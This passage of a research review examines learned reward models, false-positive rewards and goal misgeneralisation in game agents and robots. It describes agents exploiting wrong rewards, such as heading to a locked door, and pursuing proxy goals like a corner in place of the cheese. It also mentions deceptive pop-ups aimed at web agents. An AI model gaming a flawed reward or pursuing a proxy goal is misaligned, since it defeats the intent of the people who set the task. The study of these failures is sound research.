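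On a real robot, the same frozen reward model scored recordings of four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate. For each task, the researchers trained a critic on these scores and used it to adjust the robot's movements at test time. The policy's average success rate was 34.5% with the critic and 17% without it. The policy's parameters did not change during these tests, so a learned reward can improve a frozen policy when it is used to train a critic. But the policy had already learned from 50 demonstrations of each task, and the critic had trained on those and another 50 attempts. Only the reward model was new to the tasks, so the results are good evidence that its scores carried over, but little evidence of how a policy handles an unseen instruction.

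### Practice in varied settings before deployment

A developer can also train a policy with reinforcement learning before deployment and then freeze it. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with imitation learning, using the VLA model OpenVLA. A simulated robot had to pick up an object and put it in a container.

Training varied the table, the object and the positions, with 16 tables and 16 objects. The tests then changed at least one factor in a way the model had not encountered. These changes fell into three groups:

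- **Vision:** new tables, textures and image noise.
- **Semantics:** new objects, containers and wordings, and scenes where the robot had to choose between two objects or two containers.
- **Execution:** new starting positions for the robot, object and container, and objects that moved during the attempt.

Reinforcement learning performed substantially better than imitation in execution, moderately better in semantics and about equally well in vision. This fits Bahdanau and colleagues' distinction, since practice mainly improved how the robot did the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained by imitation drifts into situations its demonstrations never covered, while one trained by trial and error can learn to recover.

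The simulator gave a sparse reward when the robot completed a stage of the task. The gains show that a policy trained on a correct reward can generalise better than one trained by imitation, without any practice in the test setting. Because the reward was neither dense nor learned, the gains are not evidence that dense rewards or learned reward models help.

The moderate gain in semantics is harder to interpret, because a policy can recognise a new object without obeying an instruction to choose it. Choosing between two objects was apparently new in the tests. If each training scene contained only one object to pick up, the policy could tell what to do from the scene alone, and even a perfect reward would not have taught it to read the instruction. The tests with two objects could reveal this, but only if someone counts how often the robot skilfully picks up the wrong one.

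## When the per-step reward is wrong

A policy that learns from a reward model, or acts on its scores, depends on that model interpreting the instruction correctly. If the model misinterprets it, the error has only moved from the policy to the reward model, and a dense reward repeats it at every step. An undeserved reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 50 over a 500-step episode, five times what a CoinRun agent gets for the coin.

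Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this problem in agents that were rewarded for behaviour an image-and-text model judged similar to an instruction. A false positive is a reward for behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does.

### How similarity scores misread instructions

Huang and colleagues describe two weaknesses of cosine similarity. The first is state entanglement, where the score depends more on shared words than on the state the agent ends up in. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings can be close even though the outcomes are very different.

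The second, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may get a high score just for picking up the tool. If the instruction is to turn off the machinery and then perform maintenance, the agent may score about as well for doing these in the wrong order.

To test for these weaknesses, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and altered one or the other. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two actions, and cut off the second action. The altered pairs still received high scores, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the scorers on expert recordings and used similar altered pairs as negative examples. (One alteration is a doubtful test. It removed the second half of the instruction but left both actions in the recording, which arguably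 still satisfied what remained.)

The paper reports that the scorers had 98% precision (the share of their approvals that were correct) on held-out recordings from the survival game Crafter. This looks too high, because the recall and F1 figures printed beside it imply a precision of about 76% for one scorer and 62% for the other. F1 combines precision and recall.

Even a precise scorer can give an untrained agent mostly false rewards, because the agent rarely satisfies the instruction. Suppose a scorer approves 95% of correct states and 1% of wrong ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its approvals are correct. Suppose an untrained agent satisfies the instruction in 1 of every 1,000 states. Over 100,000 states, the scorer approves 95 correct states and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewards are false.

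### What false rewards did to the agents

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three games whose own rewards are rare. In Crafter, the agent had a list of instructions for mining a diamond. In Minigrid, it had to visit objects in a set order across several rooms. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game known to be hard to explore, it had 97 handwritten instructions to follow.

The experiments used two scorers based on CLIP. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest image, and ELLM- compares it with a stretch of recent play. The agent could receive at most 2 points per instruction in each episode, and when it reached that limit, the system moved on to the next instruction. An agent that received 0.5 points per step for irrelevant behaviour would therefore reach the limit in four steps, and the system would move on even though the agent hadn't carried out the instruction.

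For comparison, other agents received rewards from DEIR for observing something new, regardless of the instructions. The table shows a score based on the success rate for each subtask. The games use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
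| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with a learned instruction reward than with no added reward. Some of the harm in Crafter came from the instructions, which did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Minigrid is a better test, and adding Pixl2R to DEIR there cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. But the Minigrid scorers also missed many correct states, and these results alone can't show which kind of error caused the drop.

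The researchers therefore replaced the learned scorers with simulated ones that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. Some agents also received a novelty reward called RND. "Learning" in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so a higher number means the agent earned more reward sooner.

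| Added reward | Learning | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and a reward for near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and a reward that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near-miss scorer gave a small reward anywhere within a circle around the target, so an agent could earn it while falling off a cliff. The scorer that ignored order rewarded agents for later instructions before they had completed earlier ones. Agents trained with this scorer kept trying to "walk left to the door", which they could not open without a key. They would have earned more by completing every instruction, but the easy reward near the start kept most of them from getting that far.

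Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty reward as having a scorer that misses everything, and conclude that false negatives do less harm than false positives. That seems right for these agents, but only because they could still learn from the novelty reward. With neither reward, no agent reached the goal, while with the perfect instruction reward alone, every agent did.

### Why an overestimate can do more harm

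The paper also makes a theoretical argument from the value of a state, V*(s), which is the expected return from that state under the best policy. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, a state T steps away is worth γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37. If the scorer wrongly marks an instruction as completed, so that the goal appears to be only 50 steps away, the same state seems to be worth 0.61.

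In this argument, the score serves as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of V*(s). The agent receives h as part of its reward and relies less on its own estimates of the distant future. A result from earlier work on heuristics limits how much performance the agent can lose through errors in h:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ · { E_best[Σ (βγ)^(t−1) · (V*(s_t) − h(s_t))] + E_agent[Σ γ^(t−1) · (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t))] }

Here β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means more reliance on h. Ṽ* is the best achievable value once h is part of the reward. The first sum measures underestimates along the path the best policy would take. The second measures overestimates along the path the agent actually takes. This second sum can grow because the agent goes where h is too high, which adds more overestimated states to its path.

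The argument assumes that the game's own reward is sparse and that particular states show when the agent has completed an instruction. "Open the door" fits that assumption, but "walk round the room twice" doesn't. The second sum drops out only if h is "pessimistic", which means that looking one step ahead from any state must promise at least h(s):

max over actions of [r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)]] ≥ h(s)

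Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate can break this condition, but a false negative can break it too. If h correctly values a state at 0.61 but gives 0 to every state that could follow, looking ahead gives a value of 0 and the condition fails, even though h has not overestimated anything. Another gap is that the appendix builds h from the scores by multiplying V* by a factor between 0 and 1, so an h built this way could never exceed V*. The feedback loop is a plausible explanation, but the simulated rewards are better evidence for it than the proof.

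The paper also argues that accurate rewards for subtasks should speed up learning. Without any reward, training resembles a random walk, and the time it takes grows with the square of the distance D to a good policy. Rewarding subtasks that divide this distance into four equal parts reduces the time from D² to 4 × (D/4)² = D²/4. This assumes that the instructions do not lead the agent on a detour, but in Montezuma's Revenge they did. Agents with the novelty reward jumped straight to a rope, while the others followed the instructions down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. The detour probably explains why agents learned faster with the novelty reward alone than with the perfect instruction reward alone.

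### BiMI, a more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false positives. It makes two changes to the original scorers.

The first fix is to replace the continuous score with a single reward. The researchers score a set of recordings that correctly match their instructions and choose a threshold q that about 90% of them pass. During training, the agent gets one reward when its score first passes q, and the system then moves on to the next instruction. Most correct behaviour passes the threshold, but wrong behaviour may pass it too.

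The second change reduces the reward for instructions that the scorer approves too often:

reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − p(ℓ), 0)

The first term is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. p(ℓ) is the share of steps in the previous round of training that the scorer marked as completing instruction ℓ. If it marked 2% of steps as completing "climb the ladder", a passing score earns a reward of 0.98. If it marked 70%, many of those marks were probably wrong, and the reward falls to 0.3. This reward is a simplified form of mutual information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about the instruction.

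| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, single payment only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, but combining it with DEIR was barely better than DEIR alone, so BiMI mostly removed the harm that the instruction reward had been doing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination beat DEIR alone by more than half. In Crafter, every agent with an instruction reward did worse than one with no added reward. BiMI's second change made things worse there because it reduces the reward for frequent events, even correct ones, and staying alive involves repeating actions such as drinking water.

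### Training the scorer on failures

A scorer trained only on successful recordings can ignore the instruction, just as a policy can, because giving every recording full marks fits the data perfectly. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore created failures from successful robot recordings. In one method, they kept the video but changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at cleaning the pot and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. In the other, they cut the video off before the robot had finished.

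Lee and colleagues' reward models score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success), so they judge the outcome rather than each step. Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points, even though the data still included real failures from one type of robot. The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested (0.665), but its error was much higher on some sets of recordings, including 1.394 on those from one two-armed robot.

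In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score every step from 0 to 1. They simulated robots that collided with things, missed their grasp, dropped the object or moved jerkily, as well as robots that recovered from a collision. In a recording of a dropped object, the target score rises until the object falls and then declines. The full dataset contains about 27,000 episodes, including recordings of real robots.

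DenseReward's mean absolute error was 0.081, compared with 0.289 for Qwen3-VL-4B, the general vision-language model it was built on, and 0.230 for RoboReward 8B. When DenseReward was trained without any examples of failure, its error rose to 0.131. However, the test labels followed the same scoring rules as the training labels, which gave DenseReward an advantage over models that had never seen those rules. Its error was also much higher on real-robot recordings, at 0.259.

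The simulated failures are mostly failures of skill. In none of the listed types does the robot competently complete the wrong task, such as putting the red cup in the basket when the instruction says blue. A scorer that recognises every dropped cup can still approve a robot that picks the wrong cup. The changed instructions in RoboReward are therefore more relevant to goal misgeneralisation, because they train the scorer to judge competent behaviour against the instruction.

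### Do better scores lead to better policies?

Lee and colleagues tested this in three simulated robot tasks, using reward models at various stages of training. More accurate models generally produced more successful policies (r = 0.83). The researchers then let a real robot arm practise two unfamiliar tasks under three sources of reward, starting from the same policy. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

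| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.906 on the benchmark, compared with RoboReward 8B's 0.665. The models ranked in the same order on the robot, though two models and two tasks are limited evidence. On the first task, the same arm and algorithm reached 75% with a person's judgements, so lack of skill can't fully explain why practice with RoboReward stopped at 50%.

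Average error can still be misleading, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They kept each robot recording fixed and reworded its instruction. In one case, a model gave a recording 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to 15% of recordings when only individual words changed, and to 30% when the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. The two RoboReward models never did so for more than 12% of recordings.

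This instability matters when a model has to choose between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error (0.970), but Sonnet gave contradictory judgements on 16% of recordings and Flash-Lite on 61%. When each had to pick the best of 20 attempts, Sonnet's choices had an average true score of 3.98. Flash-Lite's averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 from picking at random. Across 11 models, those with more contradictory judgements also chose worse attempts (r = 0.88 between contradiction rate and loss relative to the best attempt). Jeung and colleagues did not train any policies on these scores, so how much the instability would harm learning is unknown. But when an agent gets an unseen instruction, the wording may be new even if the task is familiar, and the scorer could reject correct behaviour throughout the episode.

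The direct evidence that DenseReward improves policies is weaker. On a real robot, adding its scores raised the success rate from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each result comes from 10 trials, so these gains are only two and three extra successes. In simulation, DenseReward did about as well as the original sparse reward or better.

In all these experiments, Fang, Dong and colleagues kept a separate reward for completing the task. In simulation, they also scaled the progress scores to add at most 1 to an episode's reward, the same as the reward for success. An agent that fails can therefore earn at most 1, while one that succeeds earns 1 plus its progress scores. This limits the damage from false positives, but without discounting, an agent could still gain by lingering in a high-scoring state before finishing. Potential-based shaping would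 remove this incentive. *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* makes the broader criticism that many learned per-step rewards are added in a theoretically unsound way that misguides training.

### Step-by-step judgements of language-model agents

Developers also use learned scores to guide agents that browse the web or plan trips. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge individual steps. In each of its 1,136 items, the model sees a situation and two responses and has to choose the better one, so guessing would score 50%. The benchmark excludes easy items, so its scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary steps.

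Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall, with 61.6%. GPT-4o scored 73.2% on planning but only 39.2% on safety, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.2% and 22.4%. On web pages with pop-ups designed to trick an agent, GPT-4o chose the right response only 17.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An agent trained with these judgements as rewards would learn to fall for the pop-ups.

These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But the results from Men and colleagues show that an average across tasks is not enough to certify a scorer, because a model that judges planning well can be wrong most of the time when someone is trying to mislead the agent.

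### Exploiting a wrong reward or misgeneralising a correct one

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge that kept heading for the locked door were exploiting a wrong reward. They were rewarded for approaching the door without the key. The CoinRun agents that run to the far wall look similar, because they also behave consistently and seem to pursue a place instead of the task. But their reward was correct, so their behaviour is misgeneralisation.

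The usual check, scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward, is unreliable when the reward is learned, because the scorer may make a mistake in the new setting that it never had the chance to make in training. Suppose a robot practises the instruction "put the blue cup on the plate" and is later found putting a red cup there instead. There are at least three explanations:

| Red cup available in practice? | Does the scorer approve the red cup? | What happened |
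|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The robot exploited a wrong reward |
| No | No | The robot misgeneralised a correct reward |
| No | Yes | The robot misgeneralised a correct reward, and the scorer shares its mistake |

In the last case, the red cup's high score can't have caused the problem, because the robot never received that score. To tell whether the reward was at fault, a researcher would need to record the rewards the robot did receive and have people check a sample.

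The scorer may have misgeneralised too, and Shah and colleagues' definition could apply to it as well as to the policy. If every cup in its training data was blue, it could have learned to approve any cup rather than only blue ones, even if all its labels were correct. A policy that then practises with red cups will learn to exploit this mistake. Even ARP, which does not search for high scores, could respond to a wrong score as it had learned to and go to the wrong object.

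The cases also need different remedies. If the scorer correctly marks the red cup as wrong, adding red cups to practice should help, because the robot would get less reward for choosing them. If the scorer marks the red cup as right, adding them would reward the wrong choice, so someone would have to correct the scorer first.

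## Training in situations that separate the intended goal from its proxy

Adding red cups to a robot's practice is an example of training an agent in distinguishing situations, where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. This more general remedy also suggests a rival explanation of what corrects an agent's goal. Perhaps feedback from distinguishing situations corrects the goal, and how often the agent receives a reward matters little.

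In the studies that test this, the agents received only a view of the game and a reward, with no text instructions, so the results are indirect evidence about instruction-following agents.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. When the share was just 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, the agents were far less likely to miss the coin and run on to the end of the level. Larger shares reduced this failure further.

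All these agents had the same sparse reward for reaching the coin. The difference was that, once the coin was moved, running to the wall no longer earned as much as going for the coin. Moving the coin didn't make the reward more frequent, and an agent that ran to the wall would have received it less often than before.

The training levels don't have to include every place where the coin might later appear. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere in the level.

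In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the agent more likely to pursue the cheese, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the reward was. The agent may have kept relying on location because heading for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

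### Why a good average can hide a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough, and how a training method could make more of them. Their explanation relies on regret, the gap between the return a policy earns in a level and the best return any policy could earn there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best possible return is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.2, its regret is 0.7. If walls block every route to the cheese, the agent's regret is 0, because no policy could do better.

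Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its average return over the training levels. Training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within some tolerance ε of the maximum.

Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that the cheese is in the corner in the other 99%. The cheese is always reachable, and a policy gets a return of 1 for reaching it and 0 for missing it. One policy always goes to the corner. Another looks for the cheese but fails to reach it 1.5% of the time, whatever the level.

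| | Goes to the corner | Looks for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the cheese in the corner | 1 | 0.985 |
| Return with the cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.985 |
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Highest expected regret in any level | 1 | 0.015 |

The policy with the wrong goal has the better average, so training could select it, even though it would fail every time in a setting where the cheese is never in the corner.

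In general, let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training may accept this policy. Like the earlier proof about ambiguous goals, this shows only that training can accept a bad policy.

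The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. An algorithm called the adversary picks the levels where the current policy's expected regret is highest, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible. Against the corner policy, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1. The proof that a proxy goal can't survive this takes two steps:

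1. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

With ε = 0.02, the cheese-seeking policy passes and the corner policy doesn't, no matter how rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix.

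An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return can end up picking unsolvable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method, and in one game the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels. Selecting levels for high regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of 0.

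The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent can try only one side. The best it can do is guess, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. A policy could then have a regret of 0.5 in every other level too and still count as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the rule can address this. The problem matters for robots, which usually see a camera image rather than a full map.

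### Results in three grid worlds

The experiments used 13 × 13 mazes in which the agent controls a mouse. The reward was sparse throughout, with +1 for reaching the cheese or opening a chest and nothing otherwise. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents with 0% and 100%. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

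With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the share needed for the agent to pursue the intended goal differed between games.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

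Below these shares, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had misgeneralised the goal rather than lost skill.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce distinguishing levels only from other distinguishing levels.

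In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, but every version of these methods led to the intended goal. Some versions succeeded with an even smaller share. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

Longer training only partly substituted for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. However, the regret-based methods must also play levels just to estimate regret, and each run took about twice as long.

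How prominently the proxy appears in the agent's input also affects how much corrective feedback the agent needs. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and six identical ones for the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to make the dish easier to learn. Even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels when there was a single copy, but adding copies made agents much more prone to pursue the dish, although the reward and the mix of levels stayed the same.

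These results are good evidence that a sparse reward can correct an agent's goal if the agent trains in enough situations that distinguish the goal from its proxy. In Keys and Chests, the proxy offers more frequent successes than the intended goal, but training on a larger share of distinguishing levels still corrected the agent's goal without extra reward for approaching chests. None of the experiments compared sparse and dense rewards, though, so they don't show whether density makes a difference.

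### Where the regret-based methods fell short

The methods could not find distinguishing levels when the original mix contained none. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still succeeded, because it could create distinguishing levels itself.

Estimating regret was the other difficulty. An exact calculation requires the best possible return, which the researchers found with an algorithm that computed the best route through each maze. In most realistic settings, nobody can calculate this. The more practical estimate was:

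estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − current average return

This estimate works poorly if the agent has never done well in the level. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 0, so the level looks mastered. In Keys and Chests, the agent was unlikely to get high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

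A dense reward for approaching chests might help here. If it helped the agent find good strategies sooner, the estimate would be more accurate and levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy would be easier to recognise, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze. Some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at others. Averaging over random levels can easily hide such failures.

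### Feedback from a language model

All of these methods need a reward in the distinguishing levels. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* considers a designer who can watch the agent in such levels but has no reward there. In its experiment, which used training mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, a language model's judgements supplied the missing reward:

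1. The agent trained for 50 million steps with the game's own reward for reaching the cheese.
2. The researchers showed recordings of its behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, and asked how the training might fail to generalise.
3. Following one of its suggestions, they built mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts by the agent.
4. They formed 1,800 pairs of attempts in mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 Turbo which attempt in each pair it preferred.
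5. They trained a reward model on these preferences.
6. The agent trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with the learned reward in place of the game's.

The reward model gives a number R for each move, although GPT-4 Turbo judged only whole attempts. Training fits these numbers so that their sums predict the preferences:

P(first preferred) = exp(ΣR₁) / [exp(ΣR₁) + exp(ΣR₂)]

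If the first attempt's rewards add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the first. This gives a dense reward, but rewarding every move adds no information about the goal beyond what came from the 1,800 comparisons in mazes with the cheese moved.

GPT-4 Turbo was an imperfect judge. In a separate check with 100 attempts, half of them successful, it correctly identified whether the agent had reached the cheese 77% of the time. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, and those all needed three moves or fewer. It was also biased towards the second attempt in each pair, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. On pairs held back from training, the reward model reproduced only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's clear preferences, but the preferences it did predict were right at least 95% of the time.

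### Gains that depended on the training mazes

The researchers repeated the experiment with goal regions of size 1 to 10 and compared each agent with one trained on the game's reward for all 75 million steps. Both kinds of agent always earned the maximum in the training mazes. In test mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the learned reward improved results for sizes 2 to 7 and 9, most of all at size 4. It made no difference for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

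Reward density alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because the agent received a reward for every move in all ten cases. The learned reward apparently included a penalty for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. With a region of size 1, the cheese was always in the corner during the final stage of training, so the penalty never applied, just as in the corridor with the coin at its end. GPT-4 Turbo had compared attempts in distinguishing mazes, but the agent also needed to receive the reward in such mazes.

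The researchers also tried an equal mix of the learned reward and the game's reward, which gave no improvement for regions smaller than 4. They suggest that the penalties were too rare and mild to offset the game's reward, which the agent still earned for reaching cheese near the corner. For large regions, the benefit shrank because the ordinary agent was already learning to pursue the cheese.

One maze task can support only a modest conclusion. The researchers seem to have trained one agent per method for each region, and the lack of a gain at region 8, between gains at 7 and 9, suggests that chance played a part. Either the density or the content of the learned reward could explain the gains at the middle sizes. The result for region 1 is more informative about density, because a dense reward based on relevant judgements didn't help there. But it is only one case, and a more accurate judge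 or a longer final stage might have changed the size of the gains elsewhere.

### What carries over to instructions

The argument about average return also applies to an agent that reads text. If the instruction is treated as part of the level, then "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl" on the same table are two levels. If the instruction is "pick up the cup" in 99% of the training episodes at that table, a policy that always takes the cup has a high average return but a regret of 1 whenever the instruction is "pick up the bowl". An adversary that selects levels with high regret would choose the bowl level more often.

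Situations that separate the goal from its proxy may be easier to create when the agent follows instructions, because the designer can change the instruction without changing the scene. Fang and colleagues' robot improved after two extra recordings of the left-hand cup, which suggests that a few such examples can help. However, that robot learned by imitation, and part of its improvement may have been in skill rather than in which goal it pursued.

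The percentages don't apply to other settings, since the necessary share differed tenfold between two simple mazes and changed with the number of copies of the dish. A text encoder trained on millions of captions could make the intended goal easier to learn, and a scene that looks exactly like a familiar task could make the proxy easier to learn.

Training also can't cover every instruction a user might write. Complete coverage isn't always necessary, since the agent from Shah and colleagues handled coins outside the region where it had trained. But coin positions lie along a line, and it is less clear which instructions lie "between" or just beyond those an agent has practised.

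### When this remedy is unavailable

A designer who doesn't know the proxy may not vary the feature that would separate it from the intended goal. For example, the maze agents relied on the green channel to find a yellow line, and few designers would think to separate the colour channels of an image. Minimax regret doesn't require the designer to identify the proxy, but the set of possible levels must include some where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal lead to different behaviour. If the level generator can't move the coin, the adversary can't produce a level that shows the agent ignores it.

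Asking a language model for likely failures may help, but it leaves some of the work to the designer. GPT-4 Turbo identified the link between the cheese and its location in 80% of queries. In the published example answer, this was the second of eight possible problems, which also included moving walls and larger mazes. The researchers already knew which problem mattered, but someone who didn't would have had to test several.

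In other cases, the designer knows the proxy but can't build a situation that separates it from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can take place in distinguishing levels once someone has identified them, and mention simulators and learned models of the environment as ways to do this. This is easy when the difference is the position of a coin, but harder when the situation is dangerous or involves people whose reactions nobody can simulate well.

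They also assume that the reward is right in those levels, but acknowledge that it may be wrong in rare cases. A wrong reward could be especially harmful with this method. Suppose a scorer mistakes blue cups for red ones in dim light. A robot that correctly brings the blue cup would appear to have high regret, so the adversary would select dimly lit scenes, and training on them would teach the robot to bring the red one.

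If the designer can build the situations but has no reward for them, they can use a judgement instead, such as GPT-4 Turbo's preferences or the single human choice in *CoinRun*. If the designer can't build them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do. This depends on the agent noticing the unfamiliarity. In a level with the coin in the middle, only the coin's position is new, and a misgeneralising agent has learned to ignore that position.
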